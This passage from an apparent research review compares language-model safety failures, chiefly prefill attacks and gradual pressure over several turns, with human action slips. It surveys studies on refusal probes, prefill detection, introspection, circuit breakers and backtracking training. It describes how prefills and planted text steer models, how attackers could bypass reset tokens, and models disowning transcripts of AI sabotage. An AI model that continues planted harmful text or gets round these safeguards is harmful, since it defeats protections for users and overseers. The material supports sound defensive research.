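| Would the actor disown the result? | Weakly, if asked | Weakly, if asked | Unknown |

None of the three cases passes every test for a capture error. They differ most clearly on whether the intended and actual sequences share an opening. Dressing for dinner and going to bed both start with taking off clothes, but a refusal and a compliant answer differ from their first words. When the opening is supplied, the model starts beyond the decision point, like a driver who starts on the road home a mile past the turning for the fish store. Pressure over several turns fits much better. A reader who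 plans to ask for the murderer's name gets the same early replies as one who just wants to discuss the book, and the conversations differ only at the last request.

A lapse of control is harder to find. The driver misses the turning because he is thinking about work, but a model runs the same kind of calculation at every token and isn't doing another task at the same time. Qi and colleagues found that safety training had barely changed the model's predictions later in an answer, so there was mostly no control at that depth to lapse. An answer the model begins itself may not involve a lapse either. If the bookshop's assistant refuses 99 times in 100, it may have assigned the same probabilities on the hundredth attempt as on the others, and the software drew an unlikely token.

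The person with the door chain admits putting it on but says they didn't mean to. A model that calls its previous answer harmful makes a weaker claim, because it would presumably say the same about that text if someone else had written it.

### Does recognising harm amount to intending to refuse?

In Norman's account, an intention sets an action in motion. Recognising harm doesn't do that by itself, since a smoker can know that a cigarette is harmful and still fully intend to smoke it. The closest thing in a model to an intention to refuse would be an internal state that steers the answer towards a refusal unless something interferes.

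Kwon's experiments show that recognition of harm and refusal can each occur without the other. A prefill removes most refusals but leaves the harm score high. Without a prefill, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of harmless questions that sounded alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), although their average harm score was only 0.225. It refused 8% of the plainer questions used for comparison. Because the two sets also differed in style, Kwon treats the 59% as an upper limit on the effect of alarming words. The model still refused every harmful request that lacked alarming words, so harm had more influence. Recognition is therefore one cause of refusal, but other factors can also produce or prevent it.

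The model would have refused if it had written its own opening, but this shows only a disposition to refuse, which can exist without an intention. A driver who always stops at red lights still has that disposition while asleep in bed, without intending to stop at anything. During a prefilled answer, only the harm reading and the slight pull towards refusal that Kwon measured remain, and they are weak evidence of an intention to refuse.

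### Is continuing text a well-practised sequence?

Models practise continuing text more than anything else, and refusal training is far smaller in scale. But Norman's habits are particular sequences, such as the route home, that compete with other particular sequences. Continuing text is part of everything a model writes, including its refusals, so it can't take over from a refusal in the same sense. It is more like the lower level of control in Norman and Shallice's theory, which runs the strongest schema whether or not it is the right one.

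Agreeing and then helping is a narrower candidate, and closer to a habit in Norman's sense, because chat models learn from many examples in which an agreeable opening leads to a full answer and few in which it leads to a refusal. But Kwon found that base models depended on the opening in much the same way, so the effect doesn't require practice as a helpful assistant, though such practice may add to it. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of a model on different numbers of agreeable openings, keep their refusal training the same, and compare how often a prefill worked.

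### Data-driven slips and mode errors

Norman's category of data-driven slips, in which something in the surroundings triggers the action, fits a prefill (an opening supplied to the model) better than capture does. One smoker lost some money in a cigarette machine, fetched more change, and put it in the coffee machine instead. Unlike capture, a data-driven slip doesn't require a better-practised sequence or a shared opening. It requires only an outside event that prompts the action, and a prefill is such an event. The fit is still loose, because a prefill is the beginning of the action, whereas the coffee machine prompted the smoker to begin one. The category also doesn't cover answers that the model starts itself.

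In a mode error, a person misjudges the situation and does what would have been right in a different one. Norman describes an experimental text editor that treated typing either as text or as commands. Anyone who tried to insert the word "edit" while the editor was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and could not undo the damage. In another case, a person picked up a ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in".

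A mode error would explain only part of this failure. A model that continues a supplied opening does what would be right if the opening were a sound start to a harmless answer. On this view the interface is partly at fault, as it was with the editor, because nothing in the format marks the opening as someone else's. But the model has still detected that the request is harmful, even though it may have misidentified who wrote the opening, which is a question of self-recognition. A mode error also doesn't explain why a model would continue a harmful answer it began itself.

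### Losing the intention on the way

Norman also collected cases in which people forgot their intention but carried on with the action. One person ended up staring into the refrigerator, wondering why he was there. Researchers can look for something similar in the chains of thought that reasoning models write.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse. In several models with weak safety training, this refusal score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request and levelled off near the scores of safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, which form the fixed marker that closes the reasoning. Models that did well on safety tests, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

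Two interventions suggest that the weaker models already had much of what they needed to refuse. Turning off the 3% of attention heads chosen because they pushed the score down cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 700 examples where the score dropped especially far. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers then fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

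This is the best evidence for an intention that fades before the action, but the probe may have learned to detect harm instead of a coming refusal, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of compliance from ordinary conversations. In that case, the high scores during reasoning show only that the model detected harm in the request. The drop may also mark the model's first decision about how to answer, rather than the loss of an earlier one. But cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common, so something in the reasoning does seem to make refusal less likely.

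An instruction can also lose influence as a conversation goes on. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, told Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, then had a user ask for an answer in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one harmless exchange separated the two instructions, but never when eight did. Yet when they asked it to check for violations, it was almost perfect at identifying both the conflicting request and the answer that broke the rule.

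The instruction was still in the text, and the model could apply it when asked, but it no longer affected the reply. Norman's forgetful people, by contrast, couldn't say what they had meant to do. The intervening exchanges didn't pressure the model, so the experiment shows that distance alone can weaken an instruction. It doesn't show how much of a gradual failure over several turns comes from distance rather than the requests themselves.

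### A mistake, or agreement won by someone else

If the model had no contrary intention, its failure isn't a slip at all. It may be a mistake, in which the model follows the wrong policy correctly. Kariyappa and Suh tried to separate these possibilities by reading the models' written reasoning. They sorted each failure to follow the higher-priority of two conflicting instructions by the first step that went wrong:

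- The model missed or misstated a relevant instruction.
- It found the instructions but decided wrongly which of them applied.
- It decided correctly, then gave an answer that broke its own decision.

Only the last of these resembles a slip. In one example, a model wrote that its answer must not contain a certain code word, then included the word. Such failures accounted for most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors on the safety tasks, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B more often decided wrongly. The same visible failure can therefore be more like a slip in one model and a mistake in another. This interpretation depends on the written reasoning reflecting how the model reached its answer, and Kariyappa and Suh don't treat that reasoning as an infallible record.

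Slips of execution may be much rarer in models than in people. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) compared the two on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to work out. It found 136 cases in 144 human runs where a player's input differed from what they meant to do, 134 of which the players corrected, and seven cases in 119 successful model runs. Wrong conclusions about how a game worked were far more common in the models' runs, with 593 compared with 15 in the human runs. The human figure for wrong conclusions is probably too low, because people thinking aloud don't voice every belief, and the models couldn't make physical slips such as pressing the wrong key. Even so, the figures are a reason to look for a mistake before a slip when a model goes wrong.

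Pressure over several turns also resembles a well-known way of getting people to agree to a large request, which is to ask for a small favour first. In 1966, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned housewives and asked if several men could come to their homes and list all their household products. About 22% of women with no earlier contact agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap several days before. The rate was about 33% for women who had agreed to answer questions but hadn't yet been asked any, and 28% for those who had only heard about the caller's organisation. Most of the increase therefore came from having done the small favour.

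In a second experiment, 17% of homeowners agreed to have a large road-safety billboard in their front yards, compared with 76% of those whom a different person had asked two weeks earlier to display a small road-safety sign. Freedman and Fraser called this the foot-in-the-door technique, and suggested that people who grant a small request start to see themselves as the kind of person who helps. Meta-analyses in the 1980s found that the technique works whether or not the same person makes both requests, and that the size of the first request and the delay between requests matter relatively little.

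The homeowners meant to say yes to the billboard, so their agreement wasn't a slip, even if some regretted it later. If a model gives way over several turns for a similar reason, persuasion is a better description than capture. The mechanism is probably different, though, because the effect on people lasted two weeks, while a model in a new conversation normally has none of the earlier text to continue. The comparison with the homeowners fits even less well when someone else writes the opening of the model's reply, because the model itself never granted the first request.

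Freedman and Fraser's comparison groups suggest a way to test this in models. Researchers could compare conversations in which a model grants the small requests with others in which it only receives them, or in which the user supplies the same information. If the model is more likely to comply with the larger request after granting the small ones itself, the parallel with the foot-in-the-door effect becomes stronger.

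### The familiar version of an altered puzzle

A closer match to capture occurs when models work on problems that resemble famous ones. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 30 well-known riddles and 30 altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which can be explained by counting the days.

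The models were right on 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones, and 90.8% of their errors on the altered ones came from looking for a trick. One hundred people did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the real ones (50.5%). The researchers excluded answers from participants who had seen the riddle before, so these results don't show that people resist capture by riddles they know.

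The resemblance to capture is more than superficial because practice matters in both. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and checked whether it could reproduce the rest almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). The two versions also start the same way and diverge at one detail, like the route home and the route to the fish store. All the models answered without extended reasoning, and the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, usually detected that there was no trick.

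Extended reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent these errors. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered mathematics problems and logic puzzles, then used another model to judge whether the early reasoning reflected the changed condition. On the puzzles, when Qwen3-32B reasoned at length, 96% of its attempts reflected the change, but only 38% of those reached the right answer. With reasoning turned off, 84% of attempts reflected the change, and 74% of those were right. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning made almost no difference.

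To see where the familiar method took over, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph $r_i$ of the reasoning with a solution to the original problem and a solution to the altered one. Their contamination ratio is the share of the $p$ paragraphs that were more similar to the familiar solution:

$$C = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}\left[\operatorname{sim}(r_i, r_{\text{familiar}}) > \operatorname{sim}(r_i, r_{\text{altered}})\right]$$

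The term in brackets is 1 when the comparison is true and 0 otherwise. In reasoning models, contamination tended to grow as the reasoning went on. Contamination of up to about 40% made little difference to accuracy, but beyond that accuracy fell sharply.

Some of these errors are still mistakes in Norman's terms. One puzzle described a pair of rabbits as permanently infertile, so their number would never grow. A model reinterpreted this as temporarily infertile, which turned the puzzle back into a famous one about multiplying rabbits. It had detected the condition, but it changed its interpretation of the task and deliberately solved the wrong problem. The driver who misses the fish store makes a slip instead, because he drives home without changing his plan to stop there.

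### Do human terms mislead?

One objection to the comparison is that a model can reproduce a human pattern of errors without the human cause. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, repeated Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people often go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented the task as routine, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Two Llama models almost never followed the group in either case. gpt-oss-120B may have been reproducing a result it had learned about. Similarly, if a model was asked why its refusal had failed and answered "force of habit", the answer would be poor evidence of capture, because descriptions of human slips are widely available as training text.

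Tasks with the same label can also differ. Bose found no sign in gpt-oss-120B of the sunk-cost effect, people's tendency to persist with something because they have already invested in it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested for the effect by giving models records of unsuccessful searches. Eight of nine models were less likely to change strategy after these records than after neutral ones. But the researchers had written the records into the conversation beforehand, so the models had invested no effort in the searches. A tendency to continue patterns in the text would explain this result without any reluctance to waste past work.

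Models and people can make different kinds of errors even on the same items. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) tests ways to make models forget strings of digits as people do. Under one method, 87% of the models' wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's.

The reply is that these studies found the differences by testing whether the human terms apply, and that some similarities survive. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) used a language model to sort wrong answers to grid puzzles into seven categories of reasoning error. People and models had similar error profiles, though order effects were weaker and less consistent in the models. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, makes a related case in linguistics. Millière considers it premature to dismiss language models on the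 grounds, raised by critics, that they capture only how people use language and not the knowledge behind it. One reason is that researchers can test explanations directly by controlling what a model learns and intervening on its internal workings.

By this standard, "capture error" is a useful term for the altered riddles because it correctly predicts that better-memorised riddles will cause more errors. It is much less useful for a prefilled answer, where it predicts little beyond what ordinary text continuation does and wrongly suggests that the model was going to refuse but got distracted.

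## Can a model tell that the words it is continuing are not its own?

Norman's monitor catches a slip by comparing what happened with what the person intended. To catch a prefill this way, a model would need some record of what it was about to write and would have to check the text against it. Recognising that the text was not its own wouldn't help much unless it changed what the model wrote next.

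### A word the model didn't choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models an ordinary sentence and asked what word it brought to mind. Lindsey filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The models usually called it an accident.

A model could reach this verdict in two ways. It could reread the sentence, work out afresh what it would have said, and find that "bread" was unlikely. Or it could consult what it had computed before the word appeared, including its prediction of its own answer. To tell these apart, Lindsey changed the earlier activations without changing the text. The first step was to find a vector for each word $w$:

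$$v_w = h(w) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} h(b_j)$$

Here $h(w)$ is the model's activation just before it answers a request to talk about $w$, and the $b_j$ are 100 other words. The subtraction leaves roughly what is specific to $w$. Lindsey then added a multiple of the "bread" vector to the activations at the sentence before the prefilled word. The models became more likely to say they had meant "bread", and sometimes made up a reason why the sentence had reminded them of it. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

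Adding the vector for "bread" during the follow-up question didn't work, which suggests that the vector doesn't just make the word seem familiar when the model is judging it. Adding the vector for an unrelated word before the prefill didn't have the same effect either. The verdict therefore seems to depend on what the model had computed before the word appeared, which would include any intention to say it.

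But the injection may also have made the sentence itself seem to be about bread, so that the word looked like a reasonable response to it. Lindsey checked that models could still copy out the sentence correctly, which shows that the injection hadn't replaced the text, but not that the sentence still suggested the same things to the model. The intended word in this task is whatever the sentence brings to mind, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

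Lindsey suggests that some attention heads may compare a word with the model's earlier prediction of it, but didn't trace this mechanism. Lindsey also stresses that models' reports about their internal states are unreliable. In a related test, Opus 4.1 detected and named an injected concept only about 20% of the time.

### A topic settled before the answer begins

An intention to write a particular word is very short-lived. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) studied a longer-lasting one, the choice of topic for a whole answer, mostly in Llama-3.1-70B. Over 50 attempts at each of eight open-ended requests, such as one for an interesting food, the chat model settled on the same topic much more often than the base model did. It had apparently narrowed down the topic before writing anything.

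The researchers then prefilled the answer with a few words about a different topic, such as haggis. These were Llama's own words, taken from its reply to a request to describe haggis, so an unfamiliar style couldn't give them away. To measure the model's uncertainty about each later token, they used entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. In all eight cases, the chat model's entropy was higher when the opening followed the general request than when it followed the request it came from. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because an opening about haggis narrows down a choice that it had left open.

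Chat models also have lower entropy when they continue their own writing than when they continue another model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters, but reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of entropy based on the natural logarithm) at about 70 billion. The base version of OLMo-3-32B showed no such difference. The difference appeared after the first stage of chat training, but only for text in the assistant's turn.

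An opening the model didn't write therefore measurably affects its predictions as it continues the text. The effect seems to come partly from an internal record of how surprising recent tokens were, since pushing activations towards those typical of surprising tokens raised the entropy of the predictions. Higher entropy makes the model less sure how to continue, but it doesn't make the model stop.

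Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested whether Llama could report a prefill. They told it that there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its answer, and asked it to answer first and then give a verdict. The researchers then replaced the vectors that Llama had stored while reading the general request with those for the specific one, and did this in two situations:

- **No prefill.** Llama had freely chosen a topic and would normally report, correctly, that nobody had prefilled its answer. After the swap, the stored topic was haggis but the answer was about something else, and Llama wrongly reported a prefill. The researchers could produce this error in all eight cases, though in some it depended on when they made the swap.
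- **A prefill about haggis.** In the five cases where short prefills reliably triggered detection, Llama gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After the swap, the stored topic matched the prefill, and the probability fell below 0.01 in four cases and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The swap worked even after Llama had finished its answer and was about to assess it. Llama therefore seems to make the comparison when it needs to give a verdict, whereas Norman's monitor works during the action. The comparison is also separate from the effect on entropy. Applying only the part of the swap along the directions for surprise and entropy didn't change the verdict, while applying the remaining part had the full effect.

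The stored vectors also contain the request, so after the first swap, Llama's answer no longer fits what the user appears to have asked. Llama could detect this mismatch by comparing the answer with the request, without any record of its own intention. The results before the swap are better evidence for a stored intention, because Llama flagged haggis even though it is a good answer to a request for a food. But Llama could have done so by working out again what it would have chosen.

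Llama's explanations may not reveal what it compared. In one transcript, it flagged a prefilled answer about a colour, and its explanation was that the first sentence seemed more poetic than its usual tone. But the instructions had told it to look for changes of style, and the swaps show that the stored topic can determine the verdict.

### Planting opinions about harmless things

A model that breaks off a harmful passage may have recognised that someone else wrote it, or it may just be refusing. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by asking about preferences that a model has no reason to refuse to discuss. They wrote 1,527 questions, such as whether the model would prefer a wildflower garden or a manicured lawn, and asked each one in seven wordings. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions on which it made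 the same choice every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 of these.

The researchers then planted text arguing for the option the model didn't prefer. They put it in the model's reasoning, in the first 25 or so words of its answer, or in a complete earlier reply. They measured two things:

- **Detection:** whether the model said afterwards, when asked, that some of the text wasn't its own.
- **Resistance:** whether its final choice departed from the one in the planted text.

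Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the passages planted in its reasoning, 35% of those planted at the start of its answer and 9% of those planted in an earlier reply. It never said that its own text was not its own in the controls, where nothing had been planted. Four of the other models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, detected almost none of the planted passages.

These rates depend heavily on how the model is asked. The standard question explained what a prefill attack is but required an immediate answer. With the most helpful wording the researchers tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the passages planted in its reasoning. When they asked only whether it had written every word, without mentioning attacks, it did worse than with the standard question.

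### What gives planted text away

To estimate the separate effects of two cues, an unfamiliar style and an unwelcome opinion, Wang and colleagues had other models rewrite the planted passages in their own style while keeping the argument the same. They also planted passages that supported the model's existing preference.

For Opus 4.5, a foreign style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.73. If the model detected 10% of passages in its own style, it would detect about 34% of those in a foreign style. An opposing opinion multiplied the odds of detection by only 1.74, but it multiplied the odds of resistance by 32.4, while style had little consistent effect on resistance. Part of this difference comes from the design, because a model has no reason to resist an opinion it already holds. But resistance also increased with how consistently Opus 4.5 had preferred an option across the seven wordings,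 while detection stayed about the same.

The importance of style varies between models. Gemini 3 Flash was better at detecting opposing opinions, but no better at detecting passages in a foreign style. Even extreme changes of style didn't help some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 99.7% of passages rewritten in pirate dialect, while DeepSeek V3 detected none.

Some cues have nothing to do with authorship. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added tags to messages written by GPT-5.2. The models could see these tags, but people using the software's viewer couldn't. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written a message, and removing them changed its attribution rate on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points.

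Some models were also more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had solved the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful session by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it remembered "the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every coding session, including most of its own successful ones, so it would have looked like an excellent detector in a test that included only other models' work.

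A more alarming result has the same problem. In 500 synthetic transcripts of AI agents behaving badly, for example by sabotaging research, Opus 4.5 said it hadn't written the earlier messages 88% of the time. The researchers had no comparable transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had behaved that way itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would have disowned its own misconduct.

### Noticing and stopping come apart

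Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across the models and conditions in the preference experiment ($r = 0.08$). This correlation includes passages that agreed with the model, where there was little to resist, so it doesn't show that the two are unrelated in every situation. The results for Opus 4.5 on opposing passages alone show more directly that detection and resistance are separate.

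| Where the planted text was | Detected | Detected but not resisted | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Planting text at the start of the answer is the closest match to an ordinary prefill. When an opinion was planted there, Opus 4.5 went along with it in about four fifths of the cases it detected. When the text was planted in an earlier reply, the model rarely detected it, but often returned to its own preference when answering in a new turn.

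The detection question came after the answer, so these figures don't show that Opus 4.5 knew about the planted text while it was writing. It may have recognised the text only when asked, as the experiments on Llama would suggest. Wang and colleagues found further support for this when they replaced one of the assistant's messages in each conversation and asked 14 models only to continue. Fewer than 1% of each model's continuations mentioned tampering. In one conversation, the replacement was an irrelevant passage about a software tool. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 was certain that someone had inserted the passage, but it ignored the passage when continuing the conversation.

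Warning a model in advance may bring detection and resistance closer together. When the researchers told Opus 4.5 that some of its text might come from someone else, its resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points and its detection by 24 to 28 points. But the warning also included an instruction not to let such text steer it, so the model may have resisted more because it was following that instruction. In one condition, the warning also raised the rate at which Opus 4.5 departed from untampered text, from 1% to 12%.

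When a model resists planted words without noticing that they are not its own, the result often looks like an ordinary change of mind. In one case, the planted opening praised colour-coded folders. Opus 4.5 finished the sentence, began the next with "Actually", and argued for text labels. Claude 3.5 Haiku's late refusal also changed direction at the start of a new sentence.

Resistance and detection separated even more clearly when the researchers repeated the experiment with higher-stakes material, which included moral judgements and statements about matters such as seeking power. With text planted in its reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%. Its balanced accuracy at detection, which averages its success on planted and genuine text, fell from 67% to 53% (guessing would give 50%). When it objected, it blamed the question or called the earlier text its own mistake, and almost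 never said that someone else had written it. A model can therefore reject planted text because of its content without recognising that the words are not its own.

### Disowning a harmful answer

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) used harmful requests to test whether models recognize that prefilled words are not their own. They prefilled the answers of ten open-weight models, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and then asked Lindsey's question, whether the model had meant to say that. Among answers where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed an average of 25.3% as intended.

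Some models claim almost everything they say, so the researchers also compared these answers with ones given without a prefill. They called the difference the recognition gap:

$$\Delta = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{no prefill}) - P(\text{claim} \mid \text{prefill})$$

The largest gap was 74 percentage points, in Qwen3-14B, which still labeled 12.7% of its prefilled answers as its own. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps.

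A model could produce a large gap without recognising a prefill, just by disowning harmful text, because the answers without a prefill were mostly refusals and the prefilled ones were mostly harmful. The models' stated reasons fit this explanation. About half of the Llama models' denials cited a policy violation, and about half of the Gemma models' cited a failure of their safety protocols.

To test the connection with refusal, Nguyen and colleagues found a direction $\hat{r}$ in each model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and contributes to refusal. They then altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write along that direction:

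$$W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W$$

where $W$ is a weight matrix that adds to the model's activations. The recognition gap fell to within 6 percentage points of zero in all six models tested. Removing a random direction also reduced the gap in several models, and in Qwen3-14B did so by about as much. The clearest result came from Gemma-3-27B, where random directions left an average gap of 17.6 points and removing the refusal direction left 2.4.

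Two Qwen models that had often disowned harmful prefills showed almost no recognition gap when the prefills were harmless and on unrelated subjects, so they seem to have been reacting to harmful content. Two Gemma models had gaps at least as large as before, so harm can't be the only cue they used.

The wording of the question mattered here too. When the researchers asked if anyone had tampered with the answer, three of the Qwen models almost always answered no, with or without a prefill. They would deny having meant to write a harmful answer, but not report that someone else had interfered with it. A developer who asked only one of these questions would get a very different idea of what these models could recognise, depending on which one they asked.

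Nguyen and colleagues also trained nine models to claim their ordinary answers and disown prefilled ones. The recognition gap widened in every model with 8 billion parameters or more, mainly because the models claimed more of their ordinary answers. The models didn't improve on the question about tampering. In most of them, the training also made prefills more likely to produce a harmful answer, by up to 28.6 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B.

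The training had rewarded only the models' later answers about what they had intended, not their continuations of the prefills. But a model uses the same weights for both, and the researchers think that changing the weights to improve the answers also changed the continuations. Training can therefore make a model better at disowning a harmful answer but also more likely to write one.

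## Can a model be trained to stop and recover mid-answer?

Nguyen and colleagues trained only what models report about a finished answer. Other researchers have trained how a model continues, by starting it partway into a bad answer and teaching it to recover. Their methods differ mainly in what happens to the words already written.

Suppose a reader asks the bookshop's assistant what happens in the last chapter of a detective novel. The assistant writes 60 spoiler-free tokens about the storm and the guests gathering in the library, then 8 tokens that begin to name the murderer. The table shows three ways it could recover.

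| Method | What the model writes next | What the reader ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | A reset token, then a new answer from the beginning | Only the new answer |
| Partial backtracking | A token for the kind of problem, a token meaning "go back 8", then a different ending | The 60 harmless tokens and the new ending |
| In-line recovery | A sentence saying that it shouldn't give away the ending, then a discussion of the suspects | All 68 tokens, followed by the correction |

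In each case the model's context still contains all 68 tokens. With reset and partial backtracking, software outside the model removes the unwanted words from the version the reader gets. In-line recovery doesn't need this software, but the reader sees the unfinished sentence, much as a listener hears the words a speaker then corrects.

### Refusing after a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues tried in-line recovery in 2024. They collected 256 harmful requests $x$, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained the safety-trained Llama-2-7B to write the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. The training minimised

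$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(y' \mid x')\right]$$

Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The first term scores only the refusal, so the model isn't trained to write the harmful opening. The second term covers harmless requests $x'$ with the model's own original answers $y'$, to keep its other behaviour the same. $\alpha$ was 0.2. The examples read oddly because the harmful text breaks off and the refusal starts with no transition.

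After this training, the model's rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with a five-token prefill and from 57.0% to 4.5% with a forty-token one. The rate also fell in attacks that didn't supply an opening. Under varied randomness settings, it dropped from 54.9% to 11.3% on the original 330 instructions. Against the automated search for text to add to the user's message, it dropped from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. The model's share of wins against an older OpenAI model on everyday requests fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

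Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got similar results on more models in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. They trained four open models on harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens followed by refusals, after which prefills succeeded between 0.2% and 3.0% of the time. They also trained the same models on ordinary refusals, without the harmful openings, and this didn't teach recovery. Prefills then succeeded between 10.0% and 91.0% of the time, and the rate for Llama-2 rose from 30.1% before the training to 64.5% after it.

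Also in 2024, Youliang Yuan and colleagues developed a related method called DeRTa, short for decoupled refusal training. It trains the model on refusals that follow a harmful opening, and also trains it to predict the start of a refusal at every position in a harmful answer. According to Xie and colleagues, Yuan's team had found that refusals usually begin within the first 20 tokens. Training at every position also covers refusals that begin later.

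### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, stop a harmful answer without teaching the model what to write instead. The training alters the internal activations that normally accompany harmful text and leaves those for ordinary conversations nearly unchanged. When the model starts a harmful answer, the altered activations keep it from continuing coherently.

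This works well against prefills. In tests by Xie and colleagues, prefills succeeded 0.6% of the time or less on three models with circuit breakers, and 5.4% on Llama-2. But the output after the break is often gibberish. The reader of detective novels would get 68 tokens of summary and then nonsense, with no explanation and no offer to discuss the suspects. This keeps the murderer's name secret, but when the mechanism triggers by mistake, someone who asked a harmless question gets a broken answer.

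### Starting the answer again

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models a reset token. They suspected that recognising a partly written answer as unsafe might be easier than preventing every unsafe start. Claude 3.5 Haiku's late refusal fits this idea, since Haiku recognised the disguised request only after writing out the key term.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to write the reset token $\rho$ and a safe answer after the start of a harmful one, with the loss

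$$-\log \pi(\rho, r \mid x, h_{\leq k})$$

This is Qi and colleagues' first term with $\rho$ added. The safety classifier Llama Guard 2 chose openings that were already recognisably unsafe, so that the model had something to react to. The first stage alone had little effect. On a test set of 1,033 harmful requests, Llama-3-8B reset 0.2% of its answers and Gemma-2-2B reset 2.4%.

The second stage used pairs of outputs, and trained the model to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Writing $\succ$ for "preferred to", the pairs were

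$$h_{\leq k}\,\rho\,r \;\succ\; h \qquad\text{and}\qquad r \;\succ\; r_{\leq k}\,\rho\,h$$

The first pair favours abandoning a harmful answer over finishing it, and the second favours finishing a safe answer over abandoning it for a harmful one. After this stage, Llama reset 49.9% of its answers to the harmful requests and Gemma reset 60.6%.

Training with the reset token cut the rate of harmful answers from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma, compared with training on the same data without it. With a prefill, the rate fell from 85.0% to 2.6% for Llama and from 50.4% to 11.6% for Gemma. Zhang, Chi and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each request, which tests openings the model writes itself. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer fell from 66% to 16% for Llama. Llama Guard 2 graded these answers and also helped select the training data, so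 the figures may somewhat overstate the method's benefit.

A model can also reset and still give a harmful answer. AutoDAN, an automated attack that rewrites the user's message, got harmful answers from the Llama model 37.0% of the time, although the model reset 84.5% of its answers. Only 15.5% of answers had no reset, so at least 21.5% of all answers must have been harmful after a reset. The new answer responds to the same misleading request as the old one, so a reset helps less when the request is the problem.

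On the harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first useful word, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. The models almost never reset on ordinary tasks, so the delay would rarely affect other users. Resetting also depends on the software around the model. Zhang, Chi and colleagues assume that attackers can't write the reset token or change its probability. A company can enforce this on its own service, but someone who runs an open model can block the token or read the text that the software was supposed to discard.

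### Going back part of the way

A reset discards 60 good tokens to remove 8 bad ones. It would waste far more if the answer were several pages of working code with one offensive comment. In *BSAFE* (March 2025), Sel, Li and colleagues trained models to return to a chosen point instead of the beginning.

A larger Gemma model wrote 128,000 questions with answers that began well and then drifted into toxic or dangerous text, along with a safe replacement for each bad passage. The trained model writes a backtracking token, repeats the bad passage exactly, writes a replacement token and the new text, and then continues the answer. In the bookshop example, the assistant would repeat the 8 tokens before replacing them. Each kind of violation has its own tokens, so a provider can make one kind of correction less likely without affecting the others, for example to relax the rule against medical information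 for a medical researcher.

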